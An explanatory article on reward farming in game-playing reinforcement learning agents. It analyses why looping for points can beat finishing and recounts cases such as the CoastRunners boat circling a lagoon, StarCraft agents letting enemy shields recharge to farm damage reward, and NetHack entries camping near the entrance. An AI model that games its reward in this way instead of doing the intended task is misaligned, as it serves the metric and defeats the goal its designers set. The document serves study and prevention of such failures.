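# Reward cycles and reward farming: how game-playing agents exploit score by looping, and how progress rewards prevent it

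## How a game's score becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers often train such programs on video games and commonly take the reward from the game's score. In some games, the program finds a short stretch of play that earns points each time, repeats it for as long as the game allows, and never finishes the level. The repeated stretch is called a reward cycle, and repeating it instead of playing the game through is called reward farming.

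### The basic terms

Airstriker, a small shooting game for the Sega Genesis console, can illustrate the vocabulary. The player steers a ship, shoots enemies for points and has a limited number of lives.

The program that plays the game is the *agent*. The game's *state* is everything that affects what can happen next, including the positions of the ship, enemies and bullets and the number of lives left. The agent usually sees only the screen, which shows much of the state but not all of it. It then picks an *action*, a combination of buttons such as left and fire. Researchers commonly hold each action for four frames, about a fifteenth of a second, and this is one step. After each step, the agent receives a new picture and a *reward*, which is a single number. If an enemy in Airstriker is worth 10 points, a step in which the ship shoots one down brings a reward of 10, and a step in which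 nothing happens brings 0.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) defines it formally as a function that gives every action a probability in every state. The agent typically starts by pressing buttons more or less at random. Training then adjusts the policy, often over millions of steps, so that choices that led to more reward become more likely.

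An *episode* is one attempt at the game. In Airstriker, it runs from the first playable moment until the player loses their last life. In other games, it may also end when the player completes a level or time runs out.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training aims to make it as large as possible. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight. They do this with a *discount factor*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay:

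G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, shooting down a 10-point enemy after a delay of 100 steps, or about seven seconds, adds about 3.7 to the return, instead of the full 10 it would add with γ = 1. Researchers usually train agents on the discounted sum but judge them on the undiscounted one, which is the score at the end of the game. Machado and colleagues report that agents generally do better when trained this way, and note that discounting discourages an agent from putting off scoring.

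### Score as reward

The convention goes back to the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a learning program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, defined the reward game by game, typically as the difference in score from one frame to the next. This is the *score reward*. If S is the score on the screen, the reward at step t is

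rₜ = Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁

Without discounting, these differences sum to the final score minus the starting score, because the intermediate scores cancel. An agent that maximises its undiscounted return therefore maximises its final score, regardless of how it gets the points.

The score was attractive partly because the game already had one. Researchers have to find where the console stores it in memory, but they don't have to invent a measure of good play. The score was also designed by people outside the laboratory. A researcher who designs both the test and the learning method may unintentionally make one suit the other, so Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks from an independent party. Researchers still make this argument. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) calls the Arcade Learning Environment the primary benchmark in reinforcement learning and gives as its advantage that professional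 developers made the games for human players.

The more pressing reason to use score as the reward is that rewarding only a win does not work. Farama Foundation's *Game Integration*, a guide for people who turn games into training environments, describes the ideal reward as 1 point for beating the game, since only beating the game can maximise it. But an untrained agent presses buttons almost at random and almost never wins, so every episode returns 0 and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one way of playing to another. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of NetHack, a game in which the player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Software can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that rewarding them alone provides no usable signal.

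A reward is *sparse* if it arrives rarely and *dense* if it arrives often. Many games have a dense score that rises in small amounts. In the space shooter Gradius, the player earns points for each enemy destroyed, so even clumsy play earns some reward and an agent can begin to improve. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018) reports that standard algorithms do very well on games with dense rewards where most of the difficulty lies in fast reactions, but struggle where the reward is sparse or the game requires planning more than a few seconds ahead.

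Many agents do not receive the raw score increase, because point values vary widely between games. A common fix, according to Machado and colleagues, is to keep only the sign of each reward, so that every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1. This makes it easier to run one algorithm on dozens of games, but it also removes any extra weight the designer gave to finishing. A 10-point target and a 5,000-point bonus for completing a level both earn a reward of 1.

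### How Gym Retro builds an environment

Atari games are short and simple. OpenAI released Gym Retro to extend the method to later consoles, and the software package had grown to over 1,000 games by May 2018. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) describes the four parts that make up each game in the package. Gym Retro's *Game Integration* guide prints the files for Airstriker, which show how little it takes to define a task.

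| Part | What it holds | In Airstriker |
|---|---|---|
| Game code (ROM) | The original program and its data, which an emulator runs | The Airstriker game file |
| Save state | A snapshot of the console at some point in the game, from which each episode starts | The beginning of level 1 |
| Data file | The places in memory where the game keeps its variables, and their format | Addresses for the score, the lives and a "game over" marker |
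| Scenario | The reward and the end conditions, in terms of those variables | A reward of 1.0 per point; the episode ends when no lives remain and the marker equals 1 |

At each step, the emulator advances the game with the agent's buttons held down. The software then reads the score from memory, subtracts the previous value, multiplies the difference by 1.0 and passes the result to the agent as its reward. It also checks the number of lives and the "game over" marker. If both meet the conditions for ending the episode, the next one starts from the save state. The Airstriker scenario has no term for completing a level or winning the game.

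Reading the score correctly from a game's memory takes some care. Some games store the score without its final zeros, so that 2400 on the screen is 24 in memory. Others store each digit separately, or update the digits at slightly different moments, which produces false jumps in the reward. The person who sets up the game has to play it and compare the running total of rewards with the score on the screen. This catches errors in reading the score, but it doesn't show whether the score was a good thing to reward.

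A scenario can base the reward on any variable in the data file, not only the score. It can also add or subtract a fixed amount at every step, or penalize a drop in a variable. A few lines of text may therefore be enough to change what an agent learns to do, without changing the game itself.

OpenAI no longer develops *Gym Retro*, and its code repository has been a read-only archive since May 29, 2026. Its successor is Stable-Retro, a maintained fork (an independently continued copy of the code). The Farama Foundation, which looks after open-source tools for reinforcement learning, hosts it. Stable-Retro also has over 1,000 games and keeps the same division into save states, data files and scenarios, but it supports more systems, such as the Nintendo 64 and arcade machines. The Arcade Learning Environment is now a Farama project too.

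### What the convention assumes

Score reward works as intended only if more points mean more progress. That depends on how the game's designer assigned points, and the designer had no reason to make it true everywhere. Points may mark skill or encourage players to explore a side path, and enemies may reappear so that a level isn't empty when the player returns. The Farama Foundation warns that in some games a player can get unlimited score by standing in one place and attacking the same enemy each time it respawns, and advises a different reward for those games.

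Early users of game scores as rewards did not dwell on the problems this could cause. *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) describes the score in most Atari games as something that "can be interpreted as a reward without issue". Yet the first benchmark results had already shown problems. Bellemare and colleagues found that the best policy they tested in Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape was to do nothing, because an agent that refuses to play loses no points. They also had to limit the length of episodes, since an agent in Tennis could keep a match going forever by never serving. OpenAI had the opposite problem in the boat race CoastRunners, where its agent scored too many points rather than too few. Its researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, according to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the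 wild* (2016).

Designers using this convention could also rely on how people play. A person playing a racing game assumes the goal is to finish the race, whatever the score shows, and will usually get bored of collecting the same points over and over.

People who compete for high scores cannot rely on the score alone, so they have had to write rules against a practice they call leeching. Twin Galaxies, an organisation that keeps video game records, bans it by default and defines it as gathering extra points while "engaging in activities that do not contribute to progressing" to the next stage. A record holder writing in Old School Gamer Magazine in January 2024 explains the rule with P.O.W.: Prisoners of War, a fighting game for the Nintendo Entertainment System. The player can enter the game's doorways any number of times, and the two enemies behind the first one reappear and give points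 on every visit. Without the rule, the writer says, a player could go in and out until the score reached its maximum or "they had to stop from boredom or fatigue".

Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard*, however, allows leeching, though not the use of glitches. Twin Galaxies' definition is hard to apply, and the magazine's writer calls it the most ambiguous and subjective rule in the scoring world. So even among people, a score alone is not enough to judge who played well, and those who want it to be must add a rule about progress. An agent that learns from the score reward has no such rule and can keep leeching without getting tired.

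### Reward cycles and reward farming

A *reward cycle* is a sequence of actions that returns the game to much the same situation with a net gain in reward, so the agent can repeat it. In P.O.W., for example, the player starts outside the doorway, goes in, defeats two enemies and comes out. The character is then back where it started, the enemies will return, and the score is higher.

A reward cycle must return the agent to a situation similar enough for the same actions to work again, even if a clock has run down or the character has lost a little health. The gain must be net, so a loop that earns 20 points and loses 20 is not a reward cycle. The sequence must also be repeatable. A treasure that appears only once is worth a detour but gives the agent no reason to stay. A dense reward does not by itself create a cycle. In Gradius, points are as frequent as in P.O.W., but the screen scrolls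 on by itself, so a ship that shoots enemies and survives is also moving through the level.

A reward cycle depends on both the game and the reward. Changing the scenario file may remove the cycle, even though the door and the enemies are still there. A shaping reward, which a designer adds to guide learning, can also create a cycle in a game that had none.

*Reward farming* is when an agent learns to repeat a reward cycle instead of doing what the game is meant to be about. The name comes from OpenAI's 2018 announcement of Gym Retro. While building the package, its developers found numerous games in which the agent, rewarded for increases in game score, "learns to farm for rewards" instead of "completing the implicit mission". The mission was implicit because the people who made and played the game understood it, but it was never part of the reward. A year earlier, Machado and colleagues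 had described the same behaviour in agents that maximise their score by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards. They still used the score as their measure because other researchers did.

An agent that loops for score is doing what it was trained to do. Dharna and colleagues write that NetHack agents that learned to pile up score without getting nearer to winning were "simply maximizing the feedback provided to them". A better learning algorithm would not help, because when repeating a cycle earns more reward than finishing the game, an algorithm that is better at finding high returns is more likely to settle on the cycle.

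## When a loop is worth more than finishing

Whether a reward cycle is worth more than finishing depends on how much reward each gives, how long the episode lasts and how heavily the agent discounts later rewards. A hypothetical boat race shows how these quantities interact.

A boat that follows the track finishes the race in 500 steps. It earns 2 points a step from targets along the route, plus a 500-point bonus at the finish line. A lagoon beside the start has more targets, which reappear after the boat hits them. One lap of the lagoon takes 40 steps and earns 60 points, or 1.5 points a step. The episode ends when the boat finishes or after 2,000 steps, whichever comes first.

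### The four ingredients

An agent can farm the lagoon because the targets refill, the boat can return to them, the episode continues while it does, and finishing the race would end its chance to score more. Removing any one of these conditions makes the lagoon harmless or much less attractive.

If the targets stayed down once the boat had hit them, the lagoon would be worth a single 60-point detour, and after that the only points left would be on the track. Slow refilling has a similar effect. If the targets took 200 steps to reappear, the lagoon would yield 0.3 points a step, or 600 over the whole episode, and finishing would be worth more than twice as much. Designers can easily overlook refilling when they place rewards along a route. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path becomes a trap if the items respawn, even though it seems a reasonable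 way to make the player follow the path.

The boat also needs a way back to the targets. If a current carried it out of the lagoon and down the track, it could collect them only once and then have to race. If the boat lost 60 points by returning, that would cancel the gain. In CoastRunners too, the loop depended on the layout of the level. Dharna and colleagues think the agent would probably not have circled forever on a track without a lagoon.

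For a loop to be worth more than finishing, the episode has to continue while the agent collects rewards. If the boat had fuel for only 20 laps and an empty tank ended the episode, circling would earn at most 1,200 points, against 1,500 for finishing. But a rule that ends pointless episodes may fail to stop farming. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) proposes ending an Atari episode after five minutes without any reward, because emulator bugs sometimes leave an agent stuck. An agent in the lagoon receives a reward every few seconds, so this rule would never end its episode.

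Finally, finishing has to stop the boat from earning more. Reinforcement learning commonly treats the end of an episode as a state that gives zero reward forever, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues explain in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), so a boat that crosses the line gives up whatever it could still have earned. If crossing the line instead put the boat back at the start with the clock still running, racing would itself be a loop. It would earn 1,500 points every 500 steps, or 6,000 over the episode, against 3,000 in the lagoon. With a 500-step wait after each race, the two loops would earn the same.

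Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe the general problem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent cannot often revisit the high-reward state, but it can often revisit a lower-reward state on the way there. In their example, a waiting state pays nothing, an intermediate state costs 1 point, and a goal state pays a large amount M and sends the agent back to wait. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state. Suppose a designer mistakenly makes that state pay M/20 per step. Reaching the goal pays twenty times as much as one step in the intermediate state, but the agent must then wait again. If the wait averages more than 19 steps, staying in the intermediate state is the better policy.

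They see the same pattern in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a reward function learned from human feedback stayed on the top rung of a ladder indefinitely. The learned function rewarded climbing the ladder because it was a step towards the key that completes the level. Completing the level ended the game, after which the agent could earn no more reward.

### Looping and finishing without discounting

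If a loop pays c points every L steps, an agent that repeats it for T steps earns about

cT/L

The figure is approximate because the last lap may be incomplete. In the lagoon, it comes to 60 × 2,000 / 40 = 3,000 points, while finishing earns 2 × 500 + 500 = 1,500. Looping earns more in total, although it earns fewer points per step, because the track stops giving points after 500 steps and the lagoon does not. With a time limit of 1,000 steps, both would earn 1,500 points, and with a shorter limit finishing would earn more. In general, if finishing earns F points, looping earns more whenever T is greater than FL/c.

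Whoever sets the time limit therefore also decides, perhaps unintentionally, how attractive farming is. Toromanoff and colleagues report that in easy Atari games such as Atlantis and Enduro, the agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. They recommend no limit, or in practice a 100-hour limit, partly because people took several hours to set the human records. In the boat race, 100 hours of circling would earn about 8.1 million points, while finishing would still earn 1,500.

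With no limit on play, the total from a loop grows without end, so theorists compare policies by their average reward per step. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same result. If such a game has finitely many states and never ends, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state must eventually revisit a state and then repeat the same cycle forever. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out that the agent's long-run average is the mean reward of that cycle, which for a loop is c/L. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that if a cycle achieves the best possible average, so does some simple cycle, one that passes through no state twice. Finishing earns a bonus once and then zero forever, so it averages zero, and any loop with a net gain beats it, however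 large the bonus.

Under the 2,000-step limit, the boat can score even more by farming before it finishes the race. It could circle 37 times, leave the lagoon after 1,480 steps with 2,220 points and still complete the race, for a total of 3,720. To time this, the agent needs to know how many steps remain. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a problem in which a jump earns 1 point but lands the agent in a trap, where it loses 1 point for every further step. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that receives the remaining time as an input can learn this plan, but without that input the best feasible policy is never to jump.

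The same researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot that could see how much time was left, and it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out to gain some extra distance. A game agent may also be able to read a timer on the screen. If it farms for most of the episode and then finishes, a researcher who checks only whether it completed the level will miss the farming.

### What discounting changes

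Discounting gives a loop a finite value even when there is no time limit. If the points arrive evenly, the loop is worth about

(c/L) / (1 − γ)

and a limit of T steps multiplies this by 1 − γᵀ. The table compares finishing with circling for 2,000 steps. It also includes a richer lagoon that pays 100 points a lap, or 2.5 points a step.

| Discount factor | Finishing | Lagoon at 1.5 points a step | Lagoon at 2.5 points a step |
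|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,500 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,090 | 1,297 | 2,162 |
| 0.99 | 202 | 150 | 250 |

With γ = 0.99, finishing has a discounted return of 202, compared with 150 for looping in the original lagoon. A reward 500 steps away is discounted to less than 1% of its original value, so the finishing bonus adds only about 3 points. Almost all of the return comes from the first few hundred steps, when the track gives more reward than the lagoon.

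With γ = 0.999, a reward 500 steps away still counts for about 61%. The finishing bonus now adds about 303 points, but the value of looping in the lagoon rises even more because its rewards continue after the race would have ended. Looping is now worth 1,297 points, compared with 1,090 for finishing. Looping overtakes finishing at a discount factor just under 0.9985.

A more far-sighted agent can therefore farm more, and in this race the short-sighted agent is the one that finishes. However, lowering the discount factor does not reliably prevent farming. The richer lagoon gives more reward than the track from the first step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 farms it too, for a return of 250 compared with 202 on the track. Heavy discounting also makes an agent worse at obstacles, where it must accept a loss now for a gain later.

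These figures assume that the points arrive evenly over each lap. For a reward r that the agent collects every L steps, starting d steps from now, Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018), in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, give the exact value:

γᵈ × r / (1 − γᴸ)

If the original lagoon gave its 60 points all at once, the loop would be worth about 181 at γ = 0.99 with the points arriving at the start of each lap, and 122 with them arriving at the end. The estimate of 150 lies between these values, and finishing is worth more in either case. In the richer lagoon, giving the points at the end of each lap would shrink the loop's lead over finishing to 204 against 202. A 60-point reward that the agent can collect only once is worth at most 60, but the same reward every 40 steps is worth up to 1,529 at γ = 0.999. Moving the lagoon 100 steps further away would cut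 its value by almost two thirds at γ = 0.99.

When finishing earns no more reward than an ordinary step, an agent can prefer a loop even if it discounts future reward heavily. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows this for agents that learn by imitating an expert. In a simplified case, an agent earns R for each action that matches the expert's and 0 for any other. One step from the end, it can match the expert's last move, collect R and finish, or it can alternate wrong and right moves, starting with a wrong one, and collect R on every second step indefinitely. Finishing is worth R and alternating is worth γR/(1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor. Alternating is worth more once γ exceeds about 0.618, and in practice γ is close to 1.

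In Jena and colleagues' experiments in small grid worlds, agents whose rewards were always positive did not complete the tasks. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) had already described the same incentive: an agent whose rewards are never negative can move in loops and keep collecting reward without attempting the task. Jena and colleagues show that if a wrong move earns −R instead of 0, finishing is better than looping at any discount factor.

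A time limit discourages looping only if the learning algorithm treats running out of time as the end of the task. For tasks with no natural time limit, Pardo and colleagues recommend that when time runs out, the algorithm instead add an estimate of what the agent would have earned if play had continued. Suppose the boat race had a limit of 600 steps and γ were 0.999. An algorithm that treated the time-out as an ending would value circling at about 677 and finishing at 1,090, so the agent should finish the race. With the estimate added, circling would be worth 1,500, as if there were no limit, and the agent should keep circling in the lagoon.

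### Best policy or local optimum

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what both options are worth. A learning agent has to find out, and it may circle only because it has never learned to race. Its policy is then a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes to it reduce the return, although a very different policy would get a higher return. On the screen, this looks the same as a loop that really is the best policy under the reward.

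In *Q-Learning Lab*, Jueng (2026) separates the two cases using a grid of 25 cells. The agent starts in one corner. The goal, eight steps away in the opposite corner, is worth 10 points. Pits lie four steps from the start. Falling into one ends the episode and normally loses the agent 10 points, but Jueng turned this penalty into a reward. This creates a shorter route to a reward that misses the goal, rather than a loop, but the grid is small enough for a computer to work out the best policy exactly.

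With a reward of 5 points for the pit, the agent learned to go there in all ten training runs, although the goal was the better choice even under the altered reward. With γ = 0.95 and a small penalty for each step, the pit was worth about 4.0 from the starting position and the goal 6.38. The agent kept reaching the nearby pit, which ended the episode before it could discover the goal. With a reward of 20 points, the agent again went to the pit in all ten runs, but this time the pit was the best choice, as it is whenever its reward exceeds about 7.8. Jueng admits to first misreading the 5-point case as an agent exploiting a bad reward.

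Both cases occur in real games. In CoastRunners, OpenAI's agent scored more by looping than it could have by completing the course normally. In Road Runner, by contrast, agents died on purpose to replay part of level 1 for points, a habit that *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes as a local optimum.

If the loop really is the best policy, better learning will not help, and the designer has to change the reward or remove one of the conditions that make the loop possible. If the loop is a local optimum, the reward may be fine, and the agent needs a better way to explore beyond the loop, since doubling the finishing bonus has no effect on an agent that never reaches the finish.

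In a large game, nobody can compute the best policy as Jueng did. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note that learned loopholes often involve an agent physically moving in a loop. They suggest instead estimating the return of the observed behaviour, both as it is and with the undesirable part removed. If the version with the loop earns more, the reward probably contains a loophole. For a game, a recording of a person finishing the level could supply the comparison.

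The discount factor complicates this test. Knox and colleagues calculate returns without discounting, which in the boat race gives the loop 3,000 points and finishing 1,500. But for an agent trained with γ = 0.99, finishing has the higher discounted return. If that agent circles in the original lagoon, it is in a local optimum of its training objective, even though it scores twice what it would have by finishing. It makes sense to calculate the return with and without discounting before deciding what to fix.

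### Why learning finds the loop first

An untrained agent steering at random may well hit a target in the lagoon within a few seconds, but completing the race takes 500 steps of competent steering. The points in the lagoon also arrive soon after the actions that earned them, so the algorithm can easily identify which actions to reinforce. The agent goes back to the targets more often and becomes better at circling, while its driving on the track stays poor.

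This makes leaving the lagoon look worse than it is. The learner in effect compares circling with racing at its current skill, which may be far below that of a good racer. If the boat keeps running into the banks and earns 0.5 points a step on the track, racing looks worse than circling the lagoon for 1.5 points a step. Similarly, Pardo and colleagues report that one of their simulated robots, trained without discounting and without the time as an input, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus for remaining upright.

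Some algorithms can settle on a poor choice by chance. Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the probability of each action, based on the results of the actions the agent happens to take. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that taking a bad action can make it more likely next time. This depends on the baseline, a number the algorithm subtracts from the reward to judge whether the result was good. If the baseline is too low, even a poor result counts as a success. For a simple problem with two actions, the paper proves that an agent with such a baseline has a nonzero probability of choosing the worse action forever.

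*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) extends this to a wider class of methods. The danger arises when an algorithm becomes certain too quickly of an action it keeps sampling. These proofs concern a single repeated choice rather than a long game, so they establish that an agent can lock itself into one action, but not how often game-playing agents do.

Most algorithms try other actions from time to time. One method, called dithering, is to follow the current policy but add some randomness, for example by pressing a random button in a small fraction of steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) called it the most widely used exploration method in reinforcement learning. In the lagoon, one random press pushes the boat off course for a fraction of a second before the policy steers it back to the targets. Dithering would get the boat to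 the finish only if a long series of deviations all happened to lead the same way.

Researchers study this problem with a row of N states in which the agent can move left or right. In the version used in *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the agent starts one step from the left end, which gives a reward of 0.001. At the right end, the reward is 1. According to the paper, an agent that moves at random needs about 2ᴺ⁻² steps on average to reach the right end. For a row of 50 states, that is about 280 trillion. Long before then, the agent will have found the small reward next to its starting point and learned to go there.

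*EUBRL* (2025) still says that dithering fails on tasks that need a long, consistent series of exploratory moves. It tests its own method on environments with several loops, only one of which gives the best reward.

A racing game is usually easier than such a row of states because the track has points along the way and one wrong turn does not undo all progress. An agent that strays out of the lagoon may pick up some reward on the track and gradually learn to drive there. This is much less likely if the route out is long and offers no reward, or if the agent has to lose points before it can gain any.

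A longer time limit gives an agent more time to find the goal, but also more time to stay in a part of the game where it learns nothing new. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counted how often an untrained agent reached its goal within 20,000 steps under different limits. Agents learned better with limits that produced more of these early successes, and the paper recommends tuning the limit like any other setting of the learning system. In the boat race, a shorter limit would make the loop worth less and return the boat to the start more often, but with a limit below 500 steps the boat could never finish.

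## Recorded cases of agents farming points

The lagoon in the hypothetical boat race has a real counterpart in a game that OpenAI used in 2016. Researchers have since recorded similar loops in platform, strategy and dungeon games. Each loop needs a source of points that refills, either because targets reappear, enemies heal, new enemies arrive, or the agent dies and replays part of the level.

### Items that reappear

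CoastRunners is a browser game in which the player races a boat against others. OpenAI was running its experiments at the time on Universe, a platform it released in December 2016. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) explains that an agent on this platform sees the screen's pixels and operates a virtual keyboard and mouse, as a person would. The reward in CoastRunners was the game's score, which rises when the boat hits targets along the route. The game gives no points directly for getting further round the course.

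The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It learned to turn in a large circle, timing its movement to knock over the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but the points from the targets more than made up for this.

OpenAI reported that the agent scored 20% more than human players on average, and also more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. Only the second claim shows that the loop was worth more than finishing. People playing CoastRunners are mostly trying to win a race, so an agent could beat their average score just by hitting more targets on its way to the finish. OpenAI gave no figures for the second claim. Its short post also omits the learning curve, the number of training runs and the episode length. The episode length would be especially useful, because a longer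 episode increases the score from looping but not the score from finishing once.

OpenAI suggested three directions for research. An agent could learn by imitating people, since the vast majority of them would try to finish the race. A person could also judge the agent's episodes, and OpenAI thought a very small amount of this feedback might have prevented the circling. Finally, an agent could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. The post does not report testing any of these ideas on CoastRunners or retraining the agent with a changed reward.

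CoastRunners has become a standard example, and later accounts disagree about the details. Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game and list it among the games of the Arcade Learning Environment, but OpenAI's post links to a browser game. Jack Clark explains in *Building Better AI with Kongregate Games* that Universe included many browser games from the website Kongregate. Calling CoastRunners an Atari game doesn't affect the lesson, but readers won't find it among published Atari results.

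Sources also disagree about whether the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners were a shaping reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes them as one, and uses the case to show how a badly designed shaping reward can change the best policy. According to OpenAI, its researchers used the game's existing score without adding to it. This matters for the remedy because a designer who removes a shaping reward still has the original reward, whereas removing the score from CoastRunners would have left the agent with none.

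Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer cannot find this kind of fault by analysing the reward alone, because it depends on both the reward and the level's layout. This fits how the loop works, although OpenAI did not test it by closing off the lagoon and retraining the agent. It also means that checking one level is not enough, since the same scoring rule may be safe on the first level and open to farming on the fifth.

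OpenAI's 2018 announcement of Gym Retro includes short clips of two more cases, from the platform games Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance. The characters are stuck in endless loops because they can collect points quickly that way. The reward was again the increase in score. The points may have come from reappearing items or enemies, but OpenAI did not name the source. It gave no scores and described no fix.

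The clips show that agents farmed points in games other than the boat race. But OpenAI did not say how many games it had tried, so the share that have such a loop is unknown.

### Enemies that heal

In the strategy game StarCraft II, units of the Protoss race have shields that recharge. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles from the game as a benchmark for teams of learning agents, with each agent controlling one unit. The aim is to win as many battles as possible. Learning from wins and losses alone is too hard in most of the battles, so the default reward also pays for damage and kills. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the values:

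reward = damage dealt + 10 for each enemy killed + 200 for winning

The benchmark then divides this reward by the sum of all the enemies' health, their shields and the possible bonuses, and multiplies the result by 20, according to *SMAClite* (2023), which presents a lightweight version of the benchmark. This keeps the return for a battle between 0 and 20 as long as agents can remove each point of health or shield only once. But Protoss shields recharge after a unit goes some time without taking damage, so agents can earn the same points again and the return can exceed 20.

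In the battle 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which fight at close range. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. If the Stalkers kill all five without letting them recover, they earn 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for winning, or 1,000 in total. But as long as the Zealots are alive, the Stalkers can let all five shields recharge and shoot them down again, earning another 250 points each time, which is more than the bonus for winning.

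Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, recalls in the collection by Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to damage Protoss units, let their shields recover and repeat the cycle, even though they could have eliminated the units. His first-hand account includes no measurements.

In *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a separate group's algorithm mastered every battle in the benchmark except 3s_vs_5z. In an example training run on that battle, the agents soon won almost every time. Later, their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

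These agents had already learned to win almost every time before they moved to a policy with a higher return, so they were not farming because they had failed to find the intended solution. This is what one would expect if the loop was the better policy under the reward, and it makes this the clearest case on record of further training making play worse. The change in behaviour may have been small, because to win, the Stalkers already have to shoot, retreat when the Zealots come close and shoot again, and every retreat gives the shields time to recharge. The evidence is limited, because the paper infers the strategy from the reward rule and the two curves and introduces it with the word "apparently".

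It is unclear how far anyone has fixed the problem. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers patched the shield exploit but do not explain how. The 2021 paper still reported it two years after the benchmark came out, and *SMAClite* still warned about regeneration in 2023. A flawed reward can last partly because researchers need to compare results, and *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* encourages everyone to use the default reward for this purpose. The benchmark measures agents by their win rate, so farming at least shows up in the results.

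The benchmark also offers a sparse reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing, so agents gain nothing from recharging shields. But Jakob Foerster recalls in the same collection that agents trained without the rewards for damage and kills learned to run out of the area in which the software controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battle well. The designers changed how the software handled the boundary to stop this.

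### Enemies that keep coming

NetHack keeps generating monsters for as long as the player survives, even on the first level of the dungeon. Killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper all raise the score, so an agent can gain points by staying near the entrance and fighting the monsters that appear.

Some entries in a 2021 NetHack competition farmed points. According to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers ranked entries first by how often they won the game, then by median score and then by mean score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score decided the ranking. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring entries had learned to "camp" near the entrance, killing one monster after another instead of going deeper.

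The top three entries overall were hand-written programs that did not learn their strategies. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) reports that the winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then moved quickly deeper.

Hambro and colleagues found signs that, among entries that used neural networks, the first- and third-placed ones stayed on the first level. But the first-placed entry, RAPH, used its neural network only for fighting. Its makers wrote the rules for exploring the dungeon by hand, so they probably chose to keep it there. NetHack is therefore weaker evidence that agents discover farming by themselves than the anecdote suggests, though it is good evidence that the score rewards staying on the first level, since people who studied the scoring rule came to the same conclusion.

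Using the median made caution more attractive. The competition rotated each entry through NetHack's starting characters, which range from strong fighters such as the Samurai to weak ones such as the Tourist. To raise its median, an entry had to do better with its weak characters, and keeping them on the first level protected them from dangerous monsters. A very high score with a strong character made no difference, so some entries quit a game once they had enough points, to save time for other games. An agent maximising its total score would have kept playing. RAPH ended 46% of its games by quitting.

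Camping in NetHack also differs from circling in CoastRunners because it scores far less than completing the game. AutoAscend's median score was 5,300. The minimum score for a win is 12,200, and the average in a sample of 20,000 winning games by people was 6.98 million. Camping scores better only than going deeper and dying there, which was the realistic alternative for these entries because they could not yet complete the game.

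The loop is also hard to sustain, because an agent that does not explore can easily run out of food, even though monsters keep arriving. Hambro and colleagues think that staying on the top levels is probably one reason so many characters died after fainting from hunger.

The organisers concluded that many teams had raised their scores "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon". They suggested that future competitions use a different measure, perhaps one that records achievements along the way. Researchers have since added such measures while keeping the score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents on NetHack, still uses the change in score from one step to the next as the reward, and separately reports a measure of progress through the game. The researchers can therefore detect camping, but an agent that camps still receives the same reward.

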